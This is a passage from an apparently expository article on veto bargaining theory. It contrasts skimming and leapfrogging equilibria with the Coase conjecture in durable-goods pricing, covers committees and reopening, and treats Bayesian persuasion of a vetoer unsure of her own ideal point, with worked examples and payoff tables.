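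The more patient everyone is, the less the seller earns. If the next round is worth 0.9 times the present one, a high buyer pays at most 1.2 and he earns 1.05. At 0.99, she pays at most 1.02 and he earns 1.005, hardly more than the 1 he would earn by charging everyone 1 at the start.

In such a market, the buyers with the highest valuations always buy first, a pattern called skimming. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 2 accepts a price of 1.5. A buyer who values it at 3 gains exactly 1 more by accepting than the first buyer does. If both waited, the second buyer would gain at most 1 more than the first, and she would gain it a round later. So she accepts too. After each refusal, the seller therefore knows that the buyer's valuation lies below some cutoff.

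How firmly the conjecture holds depends on the lowest valuation. If it is above the seller's cost (the "gap" case), trade is always worthwhile. The seller eventually does best to charge the lowest valuation and sell to all remaining buyers, so we can reason backwards from that last price. Fudenberg, Levine and Tirole (1985), in *Infinite-horizon models of bargaining with one-sided incomplete information*, and Gul and colleagues used this argument to show that there is normally only one equilibrium. As offers become more frequent, nearly all trade takes place immediately and the seller's profit falls to the lowest valuation.

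If valuations go all the way down to cost, sales never end. Gul and colleagues found many equilibria in this "no-gap" case. The conjecture still holds if buyers respond only to the current price. With valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, one such equilibrium has a first price of 0.091 and a profit of 0.045. A seller who could commit to a price would charge 0.5 and earn 0.25. But if buyers also respond to past prices, the seller may be able to keep his monopoly power. He cuts the price very slowly, because buyers would take any faster cut as a sign that the price was about to collapse. Wolitzky notes that a patient seller can then earn almost any profit up to the monopoly level.

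*More Goods Means More Commitment* (2026) lists other exceptions, including a seller who can limit his capacity and buyers who can leave for good. If buyers with low valuations leave at once, the seller has no reason to cut the price for those who stay. A vetoer cannot leave for good, because she can still accept the next offer after a veto.

### Endless offers to a vetoer

Ali and colleagues model veto bargaining without a last round. As in Primo's model, an accepted policy is permanent, while a veto keeps the status quo for one round, after which the proposer may offer any policy. Both parties have the same discount factor δ. The vetoer has quadratic loss, and the proposer may be risk-neutral or risk-averse. After a veto that the proposer had thought impossible, he may hold any belief about the vetoer's type, as long as it includes only types he considered possible at the start.

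The model also covers a committee that votes by majority, if its members know one another's ideal points and the proposer learns only whether his offer passed. The median member then behaves like a lone vetoer. A school board does not quite fit, because it can see the vote count.

Unlike a buyer, a vetoer may not gain by waiting, as Evdokimov also found. When an offer reaches her ideal point, she accepts it because no later offer could be better for her. Being ready to concede therefore hurts the proposer less than it hurts a seller.

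Ali and colleagues constructed an equilibrium in which the proposer skims. The highest remaining type, s, tells him all he needs to know about the past. Let P(y) be the highest offer that type y accepts, R(s) his expected gain from the types up to s, and g and F the proposer's gain and the distribution of types, as before. He chooses the next cutoff y to solve

R(s) = max over y of { g(P(y)) × [F(s) − F(y)] + δR(y) }

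The first term is what the proposer gains now from types between y and s, and the second is what he expects from the rest one round later. P(y) is the offer that leaves type y indifferent between accepting now and accepting the proposer's next offer.

If v is uniform between −1 and 1, as in the uniform example, but the proposer has linear loss, he offers exactly s when s is the highest remaining type. Suppose v is the lowest type expected to accept the current offer. If she vetoes it, he offers her ideal point in the next round, which is worth δv² to her now. She therefore accepts an offer a if a(2v − a) is at least δv², so the highest offer she accepts is v × (1 + √(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.99, this is 1.1 times her ideal point. The offers are 1, 0.909, 0.826, 0.751 and so on, and the top eleventh of the remaining types who want change accept each one. With δ = 0.9999, each offer is only about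 1 per cent below the one before, and no vetoer accepts more than 1.01 times her ideal point.

### Why the proposer gets no less and no more

As δ approaches 1, the proposer's expected gain in the skimming equilibrium approaches his gain from full delegation, where the vetoer can choose any policy up to the proposer's ideal point. If some types want no change, every type between 0 and 1 gets almost exactly her favourite policy.

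The proposer cannot get less, because he can always make a finely spaced sequence of falling offers. Each type accepts an offer that is close to her ideal point or above it. Finer spacing takes more rounds, but Ali and colleagues showed that the number of rounds grows more slowly than the loss from each round of delay shrinks, so the total loss from delay vanishes.

The proposer cannot get more, because a vetoer would accept a policy well above her ideal point only if better offers were a long way off. Suppose type 0.5 were to accept 0.6, which gives her 0.24, when 0.5 would give her 0.25. She must expect the delay to reduce the value of the later offer by at least 4 per cent. With δ = 0.9999, the proposer would have to hold out for about 400 rounds. But once the higher types have accepted, holding out would lose him 4 per cent of whatever he can still gain from the lower ones, so he does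 better to resume his concessions at once. Type 0.5 foresees this and refuses 0.6.

If every type wants some change, the offers stop falling at twice the lowest type's ideal point, which all remaining types accept. Suppose the ideal point v is uniform between 0.1 and 0.4 and the proposer has linear loss. The last offer is then 0.2. Types below 0.2 get 0.2 and the others get about their own ideal points, so the proposer gains 0.267 on average. The highest offers these vetoers would accept range from 0.2 to 0.8. A seller whose buyers would pay prices in that range would get 0.2.

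This construction requires that the lowest type be at most 0 or the highest at most 1/2. The proposer might be tempted to offer less than the planned last offer, hoping that only low types would accept. He would then know after a veto that he faced a high type, and could make a tough offer. With types between 0.1 and 0.4, the equilibrium removes this temptation. If she vetoed such a low offer, he would conclude that v was 0.4 and offer 0.8 for ever. No type gains from 0.8, so all types would accept the low offer, and he would have done better with 0.2.

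The threat fails if the highest type is, say, 0.7. He would then offer 1 after the veto, and she would gain 0.4 from it, so she might well refuse the low offer and wait. If some types want no change, the problem does not arise, because the offers fall towards 0 and there is nothing below that for him to offer. (If every type is above 1/2, he simply offers 1 and she accepts.)

### When the freedom to make more offers hurts

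In the peaked example, the proposer would like to offer 0.824 and stop, for a gain of 0.538. But after a veto he would know that v was below 0.412, and his best last offer to the remaining types would be about 0.471. Every type below about 0.648 would rather have 0.471 than 0.824. If vetoers did not mind waiting and expected just this one concession, the chance that the first offer passed would therefore drop from 0.65 to 0.26. Without a last round they can expect further concessions, and in the skimming equilibrium his gain falls to 0.5.

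| Rule | Uniform example: proposer | Uniform example: vetoer | Peaked example: proposer | Peaked example: vetoer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer | 0.296 | 0.148 | 0.538 | 0.228 |
| Endless falling offers, patient limit | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.296 |
| Best menu, with commitment | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.545 | 0.242 |

In the uniform example, the same freedom raises the proposer's gain from 0.296 to about 1/3 in every equilibrium, whether or not he skims. When some types want no change, a patient proposer can always secure roughly the full-delegation payoff with a sequence of closely spaced offers, and he can never get more than his commitment payoff. These two payoffs are equal in the uniform example because full delegation is the best menu.

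In the peaked example they differ, so the proposer may get anything from 0.5 to about 0.545. He does worst in the skimming equilibrium, but Ali and colleagues found another in which he opens with a very low offer and gets almost the whole commitment payoff. Which equilibrium two real bargainers would play depends on what each expects of the other, which the model alone does not determine.

Under endless skimming, vetoers who want change get almost exactly the policy they like best. They do at least as well as under any other rule, so a limit on the number of offers hurts them. New York imposes such a limit by allowing a district only one further budget vote. In this theory, the limit would help a school board whose beliefs resembled the peaked example if the alternative were endless skimming, but it would harm one whose beliefs resembled the uniform example.

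The proposer might also avoid the bad equilibrium by offering a menu in every round. In *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (2025), a data broker who can offer a full menu of datasets and prices each round gets his commitment payoff however patient the parties are. Ali and colleagues left open whether menus would rule out the bad equilibrium in veto bargaining.

### How long agreement takes

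In these models, a discount factor close to 1 can also mean that the next offer comes soon, if the parties discount time at a fixed rate. The solved example above, with a uniform v and linear loss for the proposer, shows the effect on delay. Suppose waiting a month reduces the value of a gain by 1 per cent, and the vetoer's ideal point is 0.1, so she is among the last to agree.

| Time between offers | Offers until she accepts | Time until she accepts |
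|---|---|---|
| A month | 25 | 2 years |
| A day | about 127 | about 4 months |
| An hour | about 620 | about 26 days |

If each round is a hundred times shorter, bargaining takes about ten times as many rounds and a tenth of the time. As the length of a round approaches zero, the number of offers grows without bound and the delay disappears. Skimming alone therefore cannot explain a long dispute between parties who could exchange offers every day. Something must also slow the offers down, as the shortage of floor time does in Congress.

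A slow procedure can even help the proposer. If each round in the peaked example took so long that later gains hardly counted, the vetoer would have little reason to wait, and his expected gain would return to about 0.538.

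## Leapfrogging: a low offer first, then a high one (2023)

Skimming can hurt the proposer because the types who remain after each veto want less change than those who accepted, and he cannot resist making them a milder offer. Ali and colleagues found that he can often avoid this by reversing the order, which they call leapfrogging. He opens with an offer so close to the status quo that only the most reluctant types accept it. If the vetoer rejects it, he concludes that she wants more change and asks for more. A school board that bargained this way would first ask voters for a very small budget increase and, if they voted it down, propose a large one.

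### An offer that only the low type accepts

Suppose v is either 0.4 or 0.6 and both parties have linear loss, so the proposer's gain equals the policy. If he knew v, he would get 0.8 from the low type and 1 from the high type. But the high type would gain only 0.2 from a policy of 1, compared with 0.4 from a policy of 0.8, so she would like him to think she is the low type.

If the proposer could offer a menu, he would choose between two menus. The first contains only 0.8, which both types accept. The second contains 0.2 and 1. The high type is indifferent between these policies, since both are 0.4 away from her ideal point, and we can assume she takes 1. The low type takes 0.2, because she likes 1 less than the status quo. If μ is the probability of the high type, the second menu gives the proposer 0.2 + 0.8μ on average, which is more than 0.8 if μ is above 0.75. If μ is 0.8, he gets 0.84.

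Without commitment, the proposer cannot get this result by offering 1 first. If the high type accepted 1, he would infer from a veto that he faced the low type, and would then offer her 0.8, not 0.2. The high type foresees this and vetoes 1. Ali and colleagues report that when the parties are patient, no equilibrium with falling offers gives him more than 0.8.

Starting at the bottom works. With a discount factor of 0.99, bargaining goes as follows:

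1. The proposer offers 0.198. The low type accepts, because the next offer will be 1, which is worse for her than the status quo.
2. The high type would also gain 0.198 from this offer. If she vetoes it, she gains 0.2 from a policy of 1 in the next round, which is worth 0.198 to her now. She is indifferent, and in equilibrium she vetoes.
3. After the veto the proposer is sure that v is 0.6. He offers 1 and would go on offering it, so she accepts.

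His expected gain is 0.2 × 0.198 + 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.832, and it approaches 0.84 as the parties become more patient. The only type left accepts his ideal point of 1, so he gains nothing from a concession and doesn't need to promise that he won't make one.

The high type is indifferent between the two offers, so a small error about her ideal point can undo the plan. If it were 0.59, she would gain 0.2 from a policy of 0.2 and only 0.18 from a policy of 1, so she would take the low offer and the proposer would lose 0.8. He can guard against this by opening with 0.15, which a vetoer at 0.59 would turn down to wait for 1. He then loses 0.05 with the low type only, or 0.01 on average.

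Leapfrogging also changes how much each type of vetoer gains. When the proposer offers 0.8 to everyone, the low type gains nothing and the high type gains 0.4. When he leapfrogs, each gains about 0.2.

### Why a seller cannot do the same

Leapfrogging doesn't work with prices, because every buyer wants a lower price. In an example from Gul and colleagues, buyers value a good at either 3 or 1. A buyer who values it at 1 accepts a price of at most 1. A buyer who values it at 3 gains at least 2 at that price and has no reason to wait for a higher one. By the skimming argument, she accepts whenever the low-valuation buyer does, so a refusal never shows that the buyer's valuation is high. In veto bargaining, by contrast, a vetoer at 0.6 refuses 0.2 because the change is too small for her.

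The difference matters most when the high type is very likely. If 99 per cent of buyers value the good at 3, a patient seller still earns only about 1 per buyer. But if the vetoer is at 0.6 with probability 0.99, a patient proposer can get about 0.992, almost as much as if he were certain of the vetoer's position.

### When the high type is very likely

A proposer who leapfrogs must wait a round for the high type, who may be by far the likelier one. He might prefer to try an offer of 1 first. Ali and colleagues showed that the equilibrium they constructed takes one of three forms, depending on μ. For patient parties and ideal points of 0.4 and 0.6, they are:

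- If μ is below about 0.75, the proposer skims. His offers fall quickly to 0.8, and he gets about 0.8.
- If μ is between about 0.75 and 0.86, he leapfrogs at once.
- If μ is above about 0.86, he opens with 1 and usually leapfrogs only after a veto.

In the middle range, the proposer does better by leapfrogging than by opening with an offer of 1, because the high type would usually veto that offer. With μ at 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.99, she would accept it only about one time in five. Opening with 1 would then be worth 0.826 to the proposer, compared with 0.832 from leapfrogging.

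If μ is 0.9, the high type accepts the opening offer of 1 about two times in three. A veto lowers the probability of the high type to about 0.75, where skimming and leapfrogging are worth the same to the proposer, so he chooses at random between them. He must sometimes skim, since otherwise the high type would gain nothing by vetoing 1 and would always accept it. But with a discount factor of 0.99, he needs to skim only about 2 per cent of the time. The usual sequence of offers is therefore 1, then about 0.2, then 1 again. His expected gain is close to 0.92.

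A proposer who could commit to delay would do better still. Suppose μ is 0.8 again and he commits to offering 1 for 69 rounds and then 0.8. With a discount factor of 0.99, a gain after 69 rounds is worth half as much as a gain now. The high type would gain 0.2 in today's terms whether she accepted 1 at once or waited for 0.8, so she accepts 1. The low type waits and takes 0.8, which is worth 0.4 to the proposer today. The proposer's expected gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88. Without commitment the plan fails, because after the first veto he would be sure he faced the low type and would offer 0.8 immediately.

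| Plan, with the high type at probability 0.8 | Low type gets | High type gets | Proposer's gain, patient limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| One final offer of 1 | Status quo | 1 | 0.80 |
| About 0.2, then 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 |
| 1, then 0.8 after a long delay (needs commitment) | 0.8, late | 1 | 0.88 |

### The most that any plan can achieve

In this example, leapfrogging does as well as the best menu of sure policies but not as well as the best plan with commitment. Ali and colleagues therefore looked for conditions under which it does as well as any plan.

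They started with Lemma 1, an upper bound on what the proposer can achieve. For any plan of offers and the vetoer's best reply to it, if some type accepts a policy a after t vetoes, that agreement can be replaced with an immediate lottery that gives a with probability δᵗ and the status quo otherwise. The proposer and every type of vetoer value the lottery exactly as they value the delayed agreement. A vetoer with no reason to imitate another type's behaviour therefore has no reason to choose another type's lottery, so the proposer can achieve with a single menu of lotteries anything he can achieve over time. For example, the delayed offer of 0.8 in the last row of the table is equivalent to an even chance of 0.8 now.

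The bound still holds if the proposer can offer menus in every round or the vetoer can send messages. But it requires both parties to discount the future at the same rate, because a single probability has to represent the delay for both.

The best menu of lotteries is hard to find in general, but it is simple when interval delegation is optimal. The proposer then offers every policy from a threshold c* up to 1, with no lotteries and no delay. In the peaked example, c* is about 0.773.

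### Reaching that payoff without commitment

The main result, Theorem 1, is that a patient proposer has an equilibrium that gives him almost his commitment payoff, although he makes one offer at a time and can promise nothing. It rests on these assumptions:

- The vetoer has quadratic loss, and the proposer is risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- No type wants more change than the proposer does, and the density of v has no gaps or infinite spikes.
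- Interval delegation is the best procedure with commitment.
- The bargaining game has an equilibrium for every discount factor and every such belief about v. This holds, for instance, if some types want no change.

The proof first deals with a vetoer whose ideal point is known to be at most c*, and then adds the higher types.

1. The best menu remains best as the proposer learns. Suppose he discovers that v lies in a range that starts at or below c*/2 and ends at or above c*. If some other procedure were better for him in that range, he could add high policies to it and so beat the original menu for the original belief. That is impossible, because the original menu was the best.
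2. Now suppose that v is at most c*, and that the proposer offers 0 and then c*. Types below c*/2 accept 0, since they would get nothing from c*. Everyone who remains accepts c*. By step 1 and the upper bound, no other continuation would be worth more to the proposer, so he is willing to offer c*. If anyone unexpectedly refused, he would conclude that v was exactly c* and ask for more, which all the remaining types would like less.
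3. Take any equilibrium for these types. If it gives the proposer less than the path in step 2, change it so that an opening offer of 0 leads to that path. He will now open with 0. Either way, some equilibrium gives him nearly his commitment payoff.
4. Add a thin slice of types just above c*. The proposer can make a slightly higher offer that leaves type c* indifferent between accepting and waiting for the equilibrium in step 3. The new types accept and the others wait. Repeating this slice by slice covers almost all the remaining types, and the last few hardly affect his payoff.

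The argument proves that a good equilibrium exists without identifying the offers the proposer makes in it. So in the equilibrium he likes best, being able to make more offers never hurts him. He does strictly better than with a single offer unless the best menu contains only his ideal point.

### An equilibrium with explicit offers

Ali and colleagues also described one such equilibrium in full. It exists if full delegation is not optimal and either some types want no change or no type is above 1/2. The proposer first offers 0, which amounts to asking the vetoer to agree to the status quo for good. Types between 0 and c*/2 accept. If she vetoes, he makes lower and lower offers, ending at c*.

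In the peaked example, types below about 0.387 accept 0 and drop out. The offers then start near 1 and fall in small steps to 0.773. Types above 0.773 get roughly their ideal points, and types between 0.387 and 0.773 get 0.773. The proposer has no reason to go lower, because every remaining type accepts 0.773. As the parties become more patient, the outcome approaches that of the best menu.

| Peaked example | Proposer's gain | Vetoer's average gain | Chance that the status quo stays |
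|---|---|---|---|
| One final offer of 0.824 | 0.538 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Endless falling offers, patient limit | 0.500 | 0.296 | 0 |
| 0 first, then offers falling to 0.773, patient limit | 0.545 | 0.242 | 0.308 |

Vetoers below 0.773 do worse than under skimming, and those above it get about the same.

The low types lose nothing by accepting an opening offer of 0, since they would reject every later offer, but they gain nothing either. A vetoer who thought there was even a small chance of a later concession would therefore refuse. Ali and colleagues noted that the opening offer can be slightly above 0 if policies come in discrete steps, as a budget in whole dollars does. The low types then gain by accepting.

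### Why falling offers are not enough

Skimming is enough to bring a patient proposer close to his commitment payoff when full delegation is the best menu, as in the uniform example. Otherwise he needs to leapfrog. According to Proposition 4, if interval delegation with a higher threshold is the only best procedure, every skimming equilibrium leaves him at least a fixed amount short of his commitment payoff, however patient the parties are.

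To see why, suppose that a skimming proposer in the peaked example came close to 0.545. He would have to agree quickly with the types above 0.387 and leave the rest with the status quo. But once they had accepted, he would face only types below 0.387, all of whom want some change. He would gain by making them a series of small concessions, and the higher types would foresee this. So any equilibrium that comes close to the commitment payoff must sometimes include an offer that a lower type accepts and a higher type rejects, and the offers cannot always fall.

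This contradicts Cameron and McCarty's earlier prediction that Congress makes concessions whenever it passes a vetoed bill again. They did not consider leapfrogging. After a leapfrogging offer, the next bill is further from the president's position. Veto records and laboratory experiments could test whether this happens in practice.

Leapfrogging was also harder to notice in earlier models because they had few rounds. In the two-round example above, with ideal points of 0.2 and 0.45, if the low type agreed first, the proposer would offer the high type 0.9 in the last round, which she likes no better than the status quo. She would therefore accept any first offer she preferred to the status quo, so the low offer would no longer separate the types. Leapfrogging needs either more than two rounds or a high type with an ideal point above 1/2, who gains even from the proposer's ideal point.

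### Which equilibrium to expect

Ali and colleagues interpret the choice between the bad skimming equilibrium and the good leapfrogging one as depending on "norms", or shared expectations about how bargaining goes. Norms can matter only because the vetoer's preferences are hidden and the proposer can make several offers. If either condition fails, the proposer's payoff is normally the same in every equilibrium. Primo showed this for repeated offers to a vetoer whose preferences are known.

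In the peaked example, whether the proposer benefits from being able to make more offers also depends on the norm. A single final offer gives him a payoff of 0.538, which is more than he gets in the bad equilibrium but less than he gets in the good one.

The explicit leapfrogging equilibrium uses the bad equilibrium as a punishment. If the proposer opens with anything other than 0, both sides expect him to skim from then on. If he opened with 0.824, for example, the vetoer would hold out because she would expect him to concede all the way down towards 0. Her holding out and his conceding are best replies to each other, so the punishment is credible. He would get about 0.5 instead of about 0.545, so he opens with 0.

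The same kind of threat supports a seller's high prices in the no-gap case, where some buyers value the good at barely more than its cost. Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that, in this case, as offers become more frequent, the seller can get any profit between zero and the monopoly level in some equilibrium. The threat is not available in the gap case.

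In veto bargaining, a proposer can reach his commitment payoff even when every type wants some change, the counterpart of the gap case in pricing. Theorem 1 also doesn't rely on a bad equilibrium as punishment, so it would hold even if none existed. The case for a high payoff is therefore stronger than in pricing. But the theorem shows only that a high payoff is possible. It doesn't rule out the bad equilibrium, and the theory gives no strong reason to expect bargainers to settle on the good one.

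### Sellers who also lose their weakest customers

In *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*, Board and Pycia (2014) found another way for low types to leave. Their buyer can abandon the seller in any round, for example to try another shop. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges the monopoly price in every round, and buyers who gain too little from that price leave at once.

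A vetoer cannot exit as Board and Pycia's buyers can, but a low opening offer lets the low types leave, because accepting it ends the bargaining. Once they have gone, the proposer can stand firm, as the seller can. But Board and Pycia's seller always gets this result, whereas a proposer may end up in the bad equilibrium instead.

Later work also makes the seller's position look less secure. *Price skimming* (2022) shows that falling-price equilibria can coexist with equilibria in which the low types leave first. According to *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026), the Coase conjecture partly holds again if there is a small chance that either side is committed to a fixed price. The seller's price is then below the larger of the lowest outside option and half the lowest valuation, and the buyer immediately accepts it or leaves.

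Ali and colleagues also asked what happens when a seller offers several varieties of a good but only one at a time. They suggested that there might be many equilibria, some as good for the seller as commitment. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* confirms this for data. A patient broker who offers one dataset at one price in each round can get any payoff from a low benchmark up to his commitment payoff. As before, he keeps to a good equilibrium because deviating would lead to a bad one. For ordinary goods whose quality is costly to provide, however, the equilibrium is essentially unique, and patient parties agree almost without delay.

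The broker's success with full menus is only weak evidence that menus would remove the bad equilibrium in veto bargaining. His best menu serves every type of customer, so he has nobody left to make concessions to. In the peaked example, almost a third of types veto the best menu, so the proposer would still be tempted to offer them something milder.

### Committees

Leapfrogging also works with a committee whose median member acts as the vetoer. In Ali and colleagues' equilibrium, each member compares the current offer with what will follow if it fails, and votes for the one she prefers. With quadratic loss, if the median prefers one of the two, so does everyone on at least one side of her, and together they form a majority.

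For example, suppose that three members have ideal points of 0.3, 0.65 and 0.9, and that the proposer offers 0.2 and then 1. Patient members prefer 0.2 to 1 if their ideal point is below 0.6. So 0.2 fails by two votes to one, as the median member wishes, and 1 then passes by two votes to one. The member at 0.3 votes for 0.2 but is outvoted, and she ends up with a policy that she likes less than the status quo.

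Leapfrogging requires that the proposer not see the vote count, so it seems more plausible with a small board that votes in private than with an electorate.

### Reopening, payments and several issues

Leapfrogging depends heavily on the assumption that an accepted policy is permanent. Suppose that it only becomes the new status quo, and that the two types are again at 0.4 and 0.6. If only the low type accepted 0.2, the proposer would know her type and could then offer 0.6, which she would accept because it is as far from 0.4 as 0.2 is. But 0.6 is the high type's favourite policy, so she too would accept 0.2 to get 0.6 next, and the proposer would learn nothing from the response to the opening offer.

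In the peaked example, a vetoer who accepts 0 has agreed only to keep the status quo. The proposer would then know that v is below 0.387 and would like to offer about 0.442 next. An offer of 0 therefore works only if accepting it ends the bargaining, and a legislature can seldom promise never to reopen an issue. Leapfrogging seems more plausible for a long contract or a one-time appointment.

Ali and colleagues left renegotiation for later work. They noted that studies of bargaining in which each agreement becomes the next status quo have generally ignored private information. In a recent study of such bargaining, *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, Sethi and Verriest (2025) found that a player with a permanent veto can sometimes gain by giving the other players more influence over proposals, because this can break up cooperation between them.

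The model also leaves out side payments, such as spending in a legislator's district in return for support. Every type of vetoer wants more money, just as every buyer wants a lower price, so payments might make it harder to design an offer that only the low types accept. But the types would still prefer different policies, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

Bargaining over several issues at once may also change the result. *More Goods Means More Commitment* studies a patient seller with many goods, each of high or low value to the buyer. If there are 100 goods, each worth 3 or 1 with equal probability, the buyer's total value is about 200, give or take 10 or 20. The seller can therefore price the whole bundle at 180 and expect almost every buyer to accept.

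If there are enough goods relative to the parties' patience, the seller earns close to the full 2 per good even without commitment. But if he can revise his offers quickly enough, he again earns only about 1 per good. Similarly, a legislature might be able to predict a president's response to a package of many bills more easily than the response to a single bill. But a buyer values every good in the bundle, whereas a president may prefer the status quo to some of the bills.

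## Persuading a vetoer who is unsure what she wants (2023 to 2025)

Every vetoer so far has known her own ideal point, but many real ones don't. A legislator who has to vote on loosening an environmental rule may have no firm view until someone shows her what the rule achieves. If the proposer pays for that research, he has some control over what she learns. Kim and colleagues were the first, as far as they knew, to add this kind of persuasion to the veto bargaining model. In the uniform example, persuasion gives the proposer twice what he gets from a single offer to a vetoer who knows v.

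### Choosing a test in advance

The method comes from economic research on how a person can influence a rational listener who knows what he is trying to do. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation she acquits everyone, and after one that always reveals the truth she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the defendants with this result are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

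The judge knows how the investigation works and draws the correct conclusion from each result. The prosecutor gains because an acquittal is equally bad for him whether she thinks guilt fairly likely or impossible. He therefore lets the investigation show for certain that 40 defendants are innocent, which makes guilt likely enough among the others for her to convict them.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems in general by plotting the sender's payoff against the listener's belief. A test replaces her prior belief with several possible beliefs that average to it, so the sender can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The most he can get is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph. For the prosecutor, that curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 1/2, so his best payoff at the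 prior of 0.3 is 0.6. The method assumes that the sender cannot distort or hide the test's result.

### What an uncertain vetoer accepts

In the model of Kim and colleagues, neither party knows v, but both know its probability distribution. The proposer designs an experiment, meaning any test or study whose result gives information about v. He can make it as precise or vague as he likes, at no cost. The vetoer sees the result, and the proposer makes one offer. She has quadratic loss, and he may be risk-neutral or risk-averse.

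Her gain from a policy p, which is p(2v − p), is linear in v, so her expected gain is p(2m − p), where m is her expected ideal point. She therefore accepts a positive offer p exactly when p is at most 2m, which is the rule of the 1978 model with m in place of v. Her uncertainty about v doesn't affect this choice, because it adds the same amount to her expected loss from every policy, including the status quo.

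By the same rule, the proposer's best offer is 2m, capped at 1, or nothing if m is 0 or less. He doesn't need a test when her prior expectation is already 1/2 or more, as in the peaked example, where v averages 1/2. He offers 1, she accepts, and his gain is 1. If she alone knew v, his best single offer would bring him 0.538, and if they both knew it he would get 0.825.

### Why a yes/no test is enough

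Only m affects the outcome, so the proposer can compare tests by the values of m that they produce. The values must average to the prior mean, and they cannot be more spread out than v itself. In the uniform example, no test can raise m to 0.9 half the time, since even the upper half of the possible ideal points averages only 1/2. Kim and colleagues solved the problem with a geometric technique that Dworczak and Martini published in 2019, but the shape of the answer follows from three steps:

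1. Suppose two results are equally likely and lead to offers of 0.4 and 0.8. If the test didn't distinguish between them, m would be the average of the two values and he could offer 0.6 for certain. A risk-averse proposer prefers that, and a risk-neutral one loses nothing. He therefore never needs more than one positive offer.
2. All the other results leave the status quo in place, so he can merge them into one bad result.
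3. For any given chance of a good result, he wants m to be as high as possible after it. The good result should therefore cover the highest values of v.

So his best choice is either to run no experiment or to test whether v is above some cutoff s. He can also reveal more about values below s, since she keeps the status quo there anyway, but revealing more about values above s would not help him.

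Matthews's model of veto threats also leads to at most two messages, but for a different reason. In his model the vetoer speaks, and the proposer offers his own ideal point unless she makes a threat. Here the proposer merges the results because he dislikes risk.

To find the cutoff, let m be the average of v above s, and let g again be the proposer's gain from a policy. Suppose he raises s a little, which excludes a small fraction of the cases that now end in agreement. He loses g(2m) in each of these cases. In the others, m rises by the excluded fraction times (m − s), and the offer rises by twice as much. The best cutoff balances the two effects:

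g(2m) = 2 × g′(2m) × (m − s)

If the left side is at least as large as the right side when s is the lowest possible type, so that m is the prior mean, he does best to reveal nothing.

When no type is below 0, a test never appeals to a risk-averse proposer, because it only makes the policy vary around an unchanged average. If v may be negative, the vetoer might want to move policy the other way, but the proposer can decline to propose that, so the policy never falls below 0, however bad the news. By separating out the cases in which v is very low, he raises m in the rest and loses only the agreement he might have had in those cases. If the prior mean is 0 or less, no offer would pass without a test, so some test always helps him.

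### The uniform example with a test

In the uniform example the prior mean is 0. Without information the vetoer accepts no change, and the proposer gains nothing.

Suppose he commissions a test of whether v is at least s, with s between −1 and 0. The answer is yes with probability (1 − s)/2. After a yes, v is uniform between s and 1, so m = (1 + s)/2 and she accepts 1 + s. His gain from that policy is 1 − s², so his expected gain is (1 − s)(1 − s²)/2, which is highest at s = −1/3. He then offers 2/3, she accepts it two times in three, and his expected gain is 2/3 × 8/9 = 16/27, or about 0.593.

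| Who knows v | Offer | Chance that the offer passes | Proposer's expected gain | Vetoer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None that she would accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetoer only | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.296 | 0.148 |
| Both | 2v, up to 1 | 1/2 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| Neither, but both learn whether v is at least −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.593 | 0 |

A vetoer who knows v refuses 2/3 whenever v is below 1/3. With the test, she also accepts it when v lies between −1/3 and 1/3, because she cannot tell these cases from the better ones. The proposer adds cases below 1/3 to the good result until the average has fallen to exactly 1/3. With a uniform distribution, this adds as much probability below that point as there was above it. The same doubling happens at every positive offer, which is why the best offer is 2/3 in both situations. (The 2023 version of the article misprints the formula for a vetoer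 who knows v. Its denominator should be 27 times 1 minus the lowest possible v.)

The proposer's gain of 0.593 is also above 5/12, the most he can get from a vetoer who knows her ideal point v. A vetoer who doesn't know v can only ensure that, on average, she is no worse off than under the status quo.

### When a test is worthwhile

The value of the test depends on how strongly the vetoer might oppose the proposer. Kim and colleagues varied the lowest possible v and kept the highest at 1. These are the proposer's expected gains under a uniform distribution and quadratic loss:

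| Lowest possible v | No information | Vetoer alone knows v | Both know v | Best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.296 | 0.417 | 0.593 |
| −1/2 | 0.750 | 0.395 | 0.556 | 0.790 |
| −1/3 | 0.889 | 0.444 | 0.625 | 0.889 (reveal nothing) |
| 0 | 1 | 0.593 | 0.833 | 1 (reveal nothing) |

If the lowest v is −1/2, the test adds only 0.04 to what the proposer gets by keeping everyone uninformed. If the lowest v is −1/3 or higher, he prefers to keep everyone uninformed. Persuasion therefore adds most to the power of making offers when that power is weakest, which is when the vetoer probably doesn't want what the proposer wants.

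Full information is a poor choice for the proposer in every row. A seller who can adjust his price to what the buyer learns loses nothing by telling her everything, since he can charge her exactly what the good is worth to her. The proposer cannot always take all of the vetoer's gain, because a vetoer with v above 1/2 gains even from his ideal point. He uses that gain by pooling those cases with worse ones. Full information also makes the policy vary, which he dislikes if he is risk-averse. Only a proposer who likes risk would want to reveal everything, and then only if no type is above 1/2.

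The test depends on the highest type but not on the lowest. If v were uniform between −2 and 1, he would still use a cutoff of −1/3 and an offer of 2/3, but she would accept less often, with probability 4/9. If v were uniform between −1 and 0.8, the cutoff would be about −0.211 and the offer about 0.589, and she would accept 56 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues proved two general results about the cutoff:

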